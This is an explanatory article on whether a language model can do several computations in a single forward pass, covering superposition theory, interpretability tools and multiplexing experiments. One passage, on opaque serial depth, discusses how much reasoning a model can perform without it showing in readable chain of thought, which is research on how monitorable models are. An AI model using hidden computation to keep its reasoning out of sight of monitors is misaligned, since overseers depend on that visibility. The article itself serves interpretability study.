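# Can one forward pass answer several questions at once?

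## What would it mean to answer several questions in one forward pass?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network takes the text so far as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A forward pass is a single run of the input through all the network's layers.

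When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought, or CoT), it spreads the problem over many forward passes, often hundreds, and produces text that people can check. Each pass is a large computation but outputs only one token. Researchers who study the internals of these networks want to know whether one pass can do two or more separate pieces of work and, if so, how much of a model's reasoning never appears in the text.

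### From a prompt to one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual description of their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token of the text occupies a token position, where the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a fixed vector for the token at that position. The layers then run in order (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 of them). Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

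Each layer has two parts, an MLP and attention. The MLP processes each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head reads from the residual stream at one position and adds the result to the residual stream at a later one. A layer has many heads that run in parallel.

All the positions of a prompt go through layer 1 together, then layer 2, and so on. An attention head in layer 30 can read from an earlier position only what the first 29 layers have written there. A longer prompt therefore gives the model more positions to compute in, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. If step B needs the result of step A, B has to happen in a later layer, wherever in the text the two steps take place.

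*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this limit into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as written text. For a standard transformer, it is proportional to the number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that its version of the measure has grown slowly across open-weight models, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4, released in 2023. If newer models do much more per pass, extra depth probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

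### Tungsten plus carbon

One example is the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten's atomic number is 74 and carbon's is 6, so the answer is 80.

By the time the text gets to "tungsten", the words "atomic number of" have already gone by, so the layers at that position have all they need to look up 74. The layers at "carbon" can look up 6 in the same way. They can even do it at the same depth, since neither lookup needs the other. The addition has to wait. Attention must first bring both numbers to one position, perhaps the question mark, and only then can layers above that point add them. (In a model whose vocabulary has a separate token for every digit, writing "80" then takes two passes.)

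Models can look up two facts and add them without writing any reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. Both were right 128 times out of 128. Greenblatt also asked a harder question: which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube? This adds a step, because the model needs the sum before it can find the element's name. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80% of the time with meaningless filler text in the prompt and 20% without it. More generally, Greenblatt found that models were better at adding N separate facts than at following a chain of N dependent ones, though by a smaller margin than expected.

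A model can handle a prompt that contains ten questions by working on each question at that question's own positions, storing the results there, and using them later, over the ten or more passes in which it writes the answers. It processes any ordinary paragraph in much the same way. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment of research discussed below, gives the example of "Michael Jordan". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about basketball, Chicago and a good deal else before the text indicates which fact it will need. Later positions then use the relevant one.

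The hard case is running more than one computation at a single position, where the model has one vector and emits one token. The tungsten question does not require this. Even if the request came last ("Tungsten, carbon: add their atomic numbers"), the model might well have recalled each number at its element's own position. The sum only requires 74 and 6, in some form, to be in the same residual stream long enough for the model to add them.

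### Four claims under one word

People often say that a model computes "in superposition". The phrase can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Sometimes the claim is about a blended input: a researcher averages the embeddings of two tokens and feeds the result to the model in place of a single token's embedding. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, call this forced superposition, and they allow any mixture whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. Only an experiment can show whether the model then works with both tokens or drops one within a few layers.

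The claim may instead be about superposed candidates, meaning several possible answers to one question in the same vector. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say that a model reasons in superposition at a position if its vector there encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. Taken literally, this includes any language model that gives real probability to more than one next token, since the final layer always yields a distribution over next tokens. The stronger claim, and the one worth debating, is that the model carries the candidates through several steps, as if following two branches of a maze, before picking one.

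Several answers can also be sub-results of one problem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper discussed above, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. At the last position of the prompt, they could read off 21, then 42 some layers higher, and 49 only near the top. One pass produced all three results, but in sequence, because each depends on the one before. The 74 and the 6 in the tungsten question are also sub-results, but they could be computed in parallel.

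The strongest claim is that one pass can work on two unrelated problems. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", they found "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later layers, and the next piece of the word, "edly", in the last few. So the model did some arithmetic alongside an unrelated task. But copying is very easy. Two problems with several steps each would be much harder, because the model would have to keep track of which intermediate result belonged to which problem. Finding "nine" and "seven" in a vector doesn't show whether it can do this, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that their method yields an unstructured collection of concepts, without showing how the model connects them.

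A fifth use of the word, feature superposition, probably causes the most confusion. It is a way of storing concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A model can cope with this by giving concepts nearly perpendicular directions, so that one vector has room for more concepts than it has dimensions, though not for an unlimited number at once. The vector at "tungsten" could hold *metal*, *light bulb*, *noun* and *74* in this way, but these are not rival answers. Conversely, two rival answers could be stored in exactly perpendicular directions, with no feature superposition. Feature superposition is therefore very weak evidence that models weigh several answers at once.

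### Decodable, causal, useful

Suppose a model has answered 80 and a researcher suspects that it worked out 74 on the way. The weakest evidence is that some method can decode 74 from the residual stream. Causal evidence is stronger, and here it would mean that replacing the 74 with 79, gold's atomic number, changes the answer to 85. The third test is whether the hidden result is useful, so that the model gets more questions right with it, or with the room to compute it, than without.

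A correct answer can be readable at a step that adds little to the model's accuracy. Coconut is a training method that feeds the model's last vector back in as its next input, in place of a written token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on logic puzzles, and they could read the correct answer at every unwritten step. When they deleted these steps, accuracy stayed at 99.0%, and across four small models the largest loss was one percentage point. The model had found the answer while processing the question, and the extra steps only carried it forward.

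Four tools supply most of the evidence on what a pass contains, and each of them invites a particular mistake.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. A powerful enough probe can score well by computing the property itself, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but intervening on what the probe had found failed to engage the mechanism behind the model's false statements.

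The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the words with the highest scores. This assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true for later layers and less true for earlier ones. A word's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't done the corresponding computation.

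Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. Take the residual stream at a given layer and work out how a tiny nudge to it would shift the last-layer vector, both at the same position and at every later one. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. Average that matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts, and the result is one fixed matrix for the layer. To read a vector, multiply it by the layer's matrix, rescale, apply the output matrix and sort the words by score. The top words are those that the vector tends, across contexts in general, to make the model say now or later. (The logit lens is the special case in which the layer's matrix changes nothing.)

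The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and attempts to replicate its results outside Anthropic have been mixed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

A word can appear in the J-lens readout without having helped to produce the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the readout whatever the task. When they swapped the Spanish direction for the French one and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap.

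Activation patching is the most direct test of cause. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. For tungsten, one could run the question again with gold, copy the vector at "gold" over the one at "tungsten", and check whether the answer becomes 85. The choice of layer matters a great deal. Copying in the first layers only changes the question, because the vector holds just the element's name at that point. Copying too late may do nothing because attention has already moved the 74 to another position, so this wouldn't show that the model never used it. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that when an experiment erases information, a spare copy or another route through the network can keep the output the same.

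Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower variant of patching, which swaps two J-lens directions and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Their prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 prompts of this type, swaps with randomly chosen alternatives gave the predicted answer 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the "spider" direction might simply have a bit of "8" mixed into it, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs.

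## How much separate computation can one vector carry in theory?

Feature superposition relies on nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these that fit into a vector grows exponentially with the vector's dimension d. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, but only when few features are active at once. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

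Features that share a vector can interfere with each other. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, and every other active feature that overlaps with this direction adds some noise to the result. At a width of d = 4096, which is common for mid-sized open models, the overlap between two random directions is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d = 1/64, or about 0.016. If k features are active at strength 1, their overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the total noise is about √(k/d). This is about 0.08 for 25 active features and 0.31 for 400, compared with a signal of 1.

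Whether a noise standard deviation of 0.31 is tolerable depends on how many features the model has to tell apart. Suppose it stores a million features and treats one as present when its reading is above 0.5. With 25 features active, noise would have to exceed six standard deviations to push an absent feature over that threshold, which almost never happens. With 400 active, 1.6 standard deviations is enough, so about 5% of absent features cross the threshold by chance. That produces about 55,000 false alarms, compared with 400 real features. The expected number of false alarms is below one only when about 45 or fewer features are active.

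Training can't do much better than this by choosing different directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a lower bound on the average squared interference under linear readout, which is close to 1/d when features far outnumber dimensions. Random directions almost exactly reach this bound. All 40 sets of directions that the paper took from released models and feature dictionaries were worse than random ones, by up to 20%. A model could still gain in ways this average doesn't measure, for instance by putting more distance between features that often occur together.

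The √(k/d) estimate is also for typical inputs. In an unlucky combination, all the overlaps add up in the same direction and the noise is nearer k/√d, or 0.39 for 25 features and 6.25 for 400. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that for a linear readout to work on every combination of k active features out of m, the vector's width must be close to k² log m. An elaborate nonlinear decoder needs a width of only about k log(m/k), but a layer of a network has to start with a linear readout, and the paper shows that adding a bias and an activation function afterward doesn't help much. A model may therefore handle nearly all its inputs well and still fail on a few unusual combinations.

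### From storing to computing

Storing 74 and 6 in the same vector doesn't add them. Most theoretical work on computing in superposition is about an operation simpler than addition, the logical AND, which produces a feature that is on only if two other features are both on. One neuron can compute this by adding the two inputs, subtracting 1 and outputting zero if the result is negative. But 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs, so a network with one neuron per pair would need about 500,000 neurons.

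*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to share the neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both A and B then indicates whether both features are on. Some of these neurons will fire because of other features, but this is rare when few features are active, so it barely changes the average. For m features, a fixed limit on how many are active, and an allowed error of ε, the layer needs on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons when each feature arrives on its own input line. When the features arrive already in superposition, as they would in a residual stream, it needs about √m/ε² neurons, times some further logarithmic factors.

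These formulas describe what happens as m grows without limit, and they are less impressive at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work out that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the saving is a factor of 20, and an allowed error of 0.1 multiplies the 25 billion by 100 and wipes it out. (The formula also leaves out a constant, which could push the figure either way.)

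Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, have sharper numbers for a narrower question: how wide must the stored vector be for simple threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it correctly? For random directions, typical inputs and the best common threshold, they get

k · (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

With 25 features active out of a million, this comes to about 4,100 dimensions, so a vector of width 4096 could support all those ANDs with roughly 25 features active. However, the formula is exact only for large k, and every AND still needs its own readout unit. The errors come in bursts, because an unusually large stray reading for one feature spoils every pair that includes that feature.

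These constructions show what some network could do. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit that no network can exceed, mainly by a counting argument. Suppose one architecture must be able to shuffle m features into any order, depending on its weights. Each of the m! orders needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log m. The same reasoning applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of m ANDs. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, then n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For n = 4096 that is about 1.4 million, ignoring the constant, whereas the number of features that n neurons can store without computing them is exponential in n.

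Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches the limit. It computes m ANDs exactly with about √m · log m neurons, and one such network can feed another without errors accumulating. But this neuron count assumes a small constant number of active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by up to v · 2^v · log m, and for v = 10 the first two factors alone come to about 10,000.

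The lower bound is compatible with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose network computes about m²/2 ANDs with far fewer than m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Computing the AND of every pair of inputs is one fixed task, while Adler and Shavit's bound is for an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A single specialised function can need far fewer neurons.

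It is less clear that training finds any of these solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons, trained to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, and took this as a sign that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target also included a linear combination of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared when this was removed. With a clean target and the usual squared error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that the network ignored half the features. It learned to share neurons between features only when they changed the loss to penalise large errors more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each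 neuron served 10 to 12 features. Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks of their own.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer makes every pairwise AND readable even with random weights, so finding such an AND with a probe wouldn't be conclusive.

### Many circuits stored, few running

A network can store far more computations than it can run in the same pass. A model that can give the atomic number of every element has more than a hundred lookups in its weights, and the tungsten question needs two of them.

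Hänni and colleagues extend their method to deep logical circuits. Small errors would grow from layer to layer, so they follow every computing layer with one that cleans up the noise, which doubles the depth. A circuit of width m and depth L, with at most s features active at any stage, then fits into a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3) · s², up to logarithmic factors and for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. If we ignore the constant and the logarithmic factors, a network of width 4096 could run a circuit about 33,000 features wide with two features active, but only about 2,100 wide with five active. The second figure is below the 4096 features that the network could handle with one neuron per feature.

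In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel considered whole small networks instead of single logic gates. They asked how many small circuits a large network can contain if it uses only a few on any given input, and concluded that the limit depends on the circuits' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. According to an August 2025 note on the post, some of the mathematics was wrong. The corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, keeps the main conclusion but changes the construction, because the original construction's errors grew too fast over several layers.

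In the corrected version, a network d neurons wide contains T circuits, each w neurons wide, and z of them run in a given pass. Every circuit neuron has copies in several network neurons, and two different circuits overlap in at most one network neuron for each circuit neuron. From the second layer on, the typical noise in a running circuit is about

√((l − 1) · z · T · w²/d²)

at layer l. The surprising part is T, since most of the T circuits are idle. But an idle circuit's weights are still in the network. The running circuits leak a little into the idle ones, the idle ones' weights pass the leak on, and some of it returns to the running circuits one layer later. Every stored circuit therefore makes the others a bit noisier, whether or not the input calls for it.

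To keep typical errors small, the number of circuits, T, has to stay well below d²/(z · w²). To keep every circuit right on every input, the limit is nearer d²/(z² · w² · log T). Ignoring constants, for circuits 16 neurons wide (w = 16) in a network 4096 wide (d = 4096), the stricter limit is roughly 600 circuits if four run at once (z = 4). If 16 run at once, the limit is about 60, fewer than the 256 that would fit side by side without sharing neurons.

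The derivation assumes that idle circuits output exactly zero and ignore small disturbances, that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated, and that the network is a plain stack of MLP layers with no attention or residual stream. A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested the framework by setting the weights of such a network by hand. The network worked when T · (w/d)² was below 0.004, which allowed little superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. If the same threshold applied to the example above, the limit would be 262 circuits, barely more than the 256 that fit in separate blocks. The advantage over separate blocks grows in proportion to d/w, so wide networks with small circuits would gain the most.

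This suggests that how much a model knows is a poor guide to how many things it can compute at once in one vector, though it doesn't give that number for a real language model.

### Why width can't replace depth

The computations so far could all happen side by side, but many problems also need steps in order. Such a problem can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows from the operations whose results it needs. The tungsten question has three nodes (two lookups and a sum) and a depth of two, because the sum needs the results of both lookups. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the width of a transformer to the number of processors in a parallel computer. It proves that a sufficiently wide transformer that repeatedly processes its own internal vectors can evaluate such a graph in a number of rounds proportional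 to the graph's depth. The paper's construction for written reasoning handles one node at a time, so the length of the reasoning is proportional to the number of nodes.

More processors don't help when each operation needs the result of the previous one. The only general way around this is to store the final answers in advance. A model can do that for a fixed fact, and may have memorised how many legs a web-spinning animal has. It can't do so when the prompt supplies the rules. A prompt can assign each of ten people a successor from the same ten in 10 billion ways, and a table that gave the answer in one step would need entries for all of them.

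Complexity theory has a formal version of this limit. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with constant depth, reasonable size and gates that can take majority votes. Under standard assumptions, such a transformer can't evaluate arbitrary logical formulas or decide whether a graph is connected once the inputs are long enough. A short prompt to a 100-layer model may be far below that length.

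### Pointer doubling

Some problems that seem to need a long chain of steps can be solved with a shorter one. Suppose a prompt lists a successor for each of 100 people and asks who comes eight places after Ann. The obvious method looks up Ann's successor, then that person's successor, and so on, for eight lookups in a row.

The alternative is to work on all 100 people at once. We write f for "successor of". In the first round, we replace every person's entry with the entry of their successor, so that each now contains f², the person two places on. Repeating this with the new entries gives f⁴ in the second round and f⁸ in the third, when Ann's entry contains the answer. This takes three rounds instead of eight, but 300 lookups instead of eight. The method works because the steps of a repeated function can be grouped in any way, so four steps followed by another four are eight steps, wherever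 one starts.

Transformers are well suited to this because attention lets every token position look something up in the same layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this ability with a task on strings of letters. The task starts at the last letter, and each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter just after it. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop leads from the final a to b, and the second leads from that b to c. They proved that a transformer can do k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, using one attention head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k. Eight hops, for example, take five layers.

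Transformers learned the same solution in training. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. The four-layer models solved up to 4 hops, the five-layer models up to 8, and the six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof. A recurrent network, which reads the string in order, needs either k layers or a very large width for the same task.

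Even with doubling, a transformer of moderate width needs a number of layers that grows at least in proportion to log k, if a widely used conjecture about parallel computers holds. Assuming the same conjecture, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that for a family of graph problems, the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the input length unless the model is extremely wide or gets an enormous number of blank extra tokens.

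Doubling also requires computing f for every input, including the 99 people the question isn't about. In the example, each person has a separate token position, so the work is spread over 100 vectors. A single vector holding the whole list would need at least 100 active features, with noise of about 0.16 on each reading at width 4096, and all 100 pointers would have to be updated in the same layer. By the estimates above, that is far too many computations to run together. When the function is a fact in the model's weights, such as "the mother of", the prompt doesn't have a token position for each person it might apply to. Most questions that chain such facts therefore probably need one lookup after another, and only experiments can show how many lookups fit into a pass.

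## Can a model give several answers to a blended input?

A small transformer can learn to classify 20 sentences in a single pass, even though every vector it works on blends words from all 20. Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) trained one with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers in *DataMUX*. Ordinary language models are not trained to do this, and they do much worse when researchers feed them blended inputs.

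### How DataMUX keeps its inputs apart

The simplest way to blend sentences is to average them word by word, so that the first vector is the average of the first words' embeddings, and so on. But the average of "I loved it" and "What a bore" is also the average of "I a bore" and "What loved it", so no later layer can recover which words came from the same sentence.

DataMUX therefore tags every word before averaging. Each of the N sentences has its own fixed random transformation φ, and the blended vector at position j is

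(1/N) · (φ₁(w₁ⱼ) + φ₂(w₂ⱼ) + … + φ_N(w_Nⱼ)),

where w₁ⱼ is the embedding of the first sentence's j-th word. In one version, φ multiplies the embedding, number by number, by a fixed list of random numbers. In another, it applies a random rotation. Either way, the same word ends up pointing in a different direction depending on which sentence it comes from, and in 768 dimensions these directions are nearly perpendicular. The transformer then processes the blended sequence as if it were one sentence.

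To separate the answers, the method puts a prefix of N tokens before each sentence. In sentence 3's prefix, for example, the third token is a special marker and the rest are padding. After blending, only the third position contains sentence 3's marker, and the transformer's final vector there identifies sentence 3. A small network takes this identifying vector, together with the blended final vector at any position, and outputs a vector for sentence 3 alone. A single classifier shared by all the sentences turns these output vectors into answers.

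The prefix also gives the transformer N extra positions, and it may use some of them to process just one sentence. These positions probably aren't the whole explanation, because a version that replaced the addresses with a separate small network for each sentence also recovered individual words very well, although its training on the actual tasks was unstable.

At first the training didn't converge, probably because the error signals from different sentences got mixed up. Murahari and colleagues solved this with a warm-up task in which the model had to name the word at each position in a randomly chosen sentence. It learned to do this almost perfectly with up to 20 sentences in the blend. The √(k/d) estimate of noise makes this plausible. In 768 dimensions, it gives about 0.16 for 20 vectors and 0.23 for 40.

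Classifying sentences is harder than recovering their words. On a sentiment task, blending 40 inputs reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The figures for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, are inconsistent. In their abstract, Murahari and colleagues report a loss of under 2 points for 20 inputs and under 4 for 40, but in their results they report a drop of 10% to 15% for 40 inputs on both MNLI and a test of finding names in text. The baseline was also weak, a transformer of the same size without large-scale pretraining. The best models of the time scored 20 to 30 points higher than the multiplexed ones.

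Blending more inputs made accuracy vary more between slots. With 40 inputs, accuracy on MNLI varied by about 10 points depending on which slot a sentence occupied. It seemed to matter little which other sentences were in the blend. When Murahari and colleagues blended each of ten inputs with 30 different sets of other inputs, the vectors they recovered for any one input stayed close together.

They also tested small image networks on handwritten digits without tags. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, as expected if a network can detect which digits are present but not which slot each came from. With tags, a simple network got about 78% of digits right when it processed eight images at once, compared with 95% for one image at a time.

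Attention is a weak point of the method. A head gives each pair of positions a single score, which in a blended sequence is roughly the sum of the scores from the individual sentences. If the head should attend to the second word in one sentence and the ninth in another, it attends to both positions in both sentences. Different heads could specialise in different sentences, but the DataMUX model did about as well with two heads per layer as with twelve, so specialisation can't explain how it handled 20 sentences.

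Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, concluded that ordinary attention mixes the inputs irreversibly. They replaced it with a linear form of attention that doesn't reduce each pair of positions to one number. On synthetic sequence tasks, their model was at least 96.5% accurate, while an earlier method reached at most 20%. Judging a sentence's sentiment probably requires few exact lookups, which may be why DataMUX did well at it.

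### Networks that divide themselves

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network designed to give several predictions for the same image in one pass. The network takes, for example, three images side by side and has three output layers. The extra inputs and outputs add only about 1% to its parameters. During training, the three images are unrelated, and each output layer learns to classify its own image. After training, all three inputs receive the same image, and the software averages the three predictions.

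Training on unrelated images is essential because it makes features from one image useless for classifying the others. When a network had three output layers but only one input image, its outputs gave nearly identical predictions, whereas the MIMO outputs differed about as much as those of separately trained networks.

To learn how the network kept the images apart, Havasi and colleagues then held one image fixed, varied another, and measured how much each of the network's 8,190 internal units changed. Almost every unit responded to only one image. The network had split into smaller networks that barely overlapped, so it did several computations in one pass with little computation in superposition.

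Dividing a network uses up its capacity quickly. As the number of subnetworks grew, each became slightly less accurate, and the averaged answer was best with two to four. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, three subnetworks raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0%. Four complete networks reached 82.7% but needed four passes. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the standard ResNet50 network didn't have enough capacity for even two independent subnetworks. Using the same image for both inputs in 60% of training examples let the subnetworks share features and raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%.

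DataMUX seems to do more than divide the vector among the sentences. Murahari and colleagues also gave each sentence its own block of the 768 dimensions, which failed beyond ten sentences, whereas random tags worked for 20 or more.

### Successors

Later work has mostly tried to make multiplexing more accurate or reduce the compute it needs, usually with fewer inputs. *MUX-PLMs* (2023) adds multiplexing to a language model's pretraining and reports models that run two to five times faster, with a 1% to 4% drop in performance. *RevMUX* (2024) keeps an already trained model fixed and trains only the parts that blend and separate the inputs. The image networks of Menet and colleagues were 0.1 to 0.7 points more accurate with two inputs than a standard network was with one, but lost 1.2 to 3.2 points with four. On a benchmark of long sequences, their transformers lost about 1 point with two inputs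 and 3.4 with four.

*Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) applies the idea to communication between devices. Its image classifier was 97.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 with two tasks in the blend and 93.1% with eight. That is good accuracy for eight tasks at once, but CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and is easy for a modern network.

The weights in a blend can also serve as tags. *MUX* (2026) combines a short run of tokens into one distribution over the vocabulary by giving each position in the run a fixed weight. It proves that the tokens and their order can be recovered exactly if and only if no two different groups of weights have the same sum. Weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 meet this condition, but 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 don't, because the first two add up to the third. With those weights, "a a b" and "b b a" both produce a blend that is half "a" and half "b". The proof covers only whether the blend contains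 the information, and a network still has to learn to use it.

### Three drafts from one pass

An autocomplete program that offers three ways to finish a sentence normally has to run its language model separately for each. In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) generated three drafts with one forward pass per step. They used the 2023 model Llama-2-7B without changing its weights.

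The model first makes an ordinary pass over the prompt, and the three most probable next tokens start the three drafts. The software then adds up the embeddings of these tokens, weighting each by the probability of its draft, and feeds the sum to the model as if it were one token. The model returns a single probability distribution for the next token. The software pairs each of the three drafts with each of the three top tokens, which gives nine candidates, and keeps the best three. It repeats this at every step.

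The software needs a way to decide which token goes with which draft. Suppose one draft ends in "New" and another in "Los". At best, the model's distribution will have both "York" and "Angeles" near the top, but it is the same distribution for both drafts, so it can't rule out "New Angeles". Shen and colleagues use n-gram tables for this, which are counts of how often sequences of two to six tokens occur in a large collection of text. The score of a token x for a given draft is

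p_model(x)^(1 − α) · p_n-gram(x | draft)^α,

where α sets the influence of the tables. Only the second factor depends on the draft. The language model supplies a list of plausible next tokens, and the n-gram tables do all the matching.

Most of the text's fluency clearly came from Llama-2-7B rather than the n-gram tables. Shen and colleagues measured the text's perplexity under a larger model, Llama-2-70B, where a lower score means the text was more predictable to that model. Text from the n-gram tables alone scored 153, compared with 5.0, 8.0 and 10.1 for the three superposed drafts and 3.8 for a single draft generated by always taking the most probable token.

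The drafts also tend to be very similar. For a prompt about the fate of the Titanic, the three drafts differed only in their last word and in whether the ship "struck" or "hit" an iceberg. A continuation that suits one draft usually suits the others, so the model could produce a useful list without tracking them separately.

With three drafts, the method was at least 5% more likely to include the right answer on two trivia benchmarks. But the first tokens of the three drafts come from an ordinary pass with no blending. When an answer is one token long, or its first token determines the rest, processing a blend may contribute little to the gain.

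Shen and colleagues tried to test directly whether the model processes all the drafts. If it processes each one independently, its output for the blend should be the weighted sum of its outputs for the separate tokens. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was at least 0.6 for the first ten steps, which they considered linear enough for short drafts.

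A model that kept only one draft could get a similar score. Suppose the outputs for three tokens are perpendicular and of equal length, and the tokens have equal weights. An output identical to one of them has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the weighted sum. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model keeps the draft with the largest weight, the similarity is about 0.88. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model carried three drafts or kept only one. The same doubt applies to other methods that feed blended tokens to a model, such as Soft Thinking and the technique in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025).

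### A blend of two countries

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported an experiment that does distinguish between these possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, α parts country A and 1 − α parts country B. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, raised α from 0 to 1 in each case, and recorded the residual stream at the blended token's position in every layer.

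For each layer, they drew a line from the model's vector for pure B to its vector for pure A, and measured how far along this line the blend's vector lay. A value of 0 means the blend matches B on this measure, and 1 means it matches A. In the early layers, the value rose smoothly with α, so a 70/30 mixture of embeddings produced roughly a 70/30 mixture of vectors.

From about 38% of the way through the layers, the vector was nearly always close to one end of the line. As α increased, it stayed near B until a threshold, then switched abruptly to A. Even when the input was as ambiguous as possible, the model usually settled on one country. Which country depended on the sentence, and the later layers didn't reverse the result.

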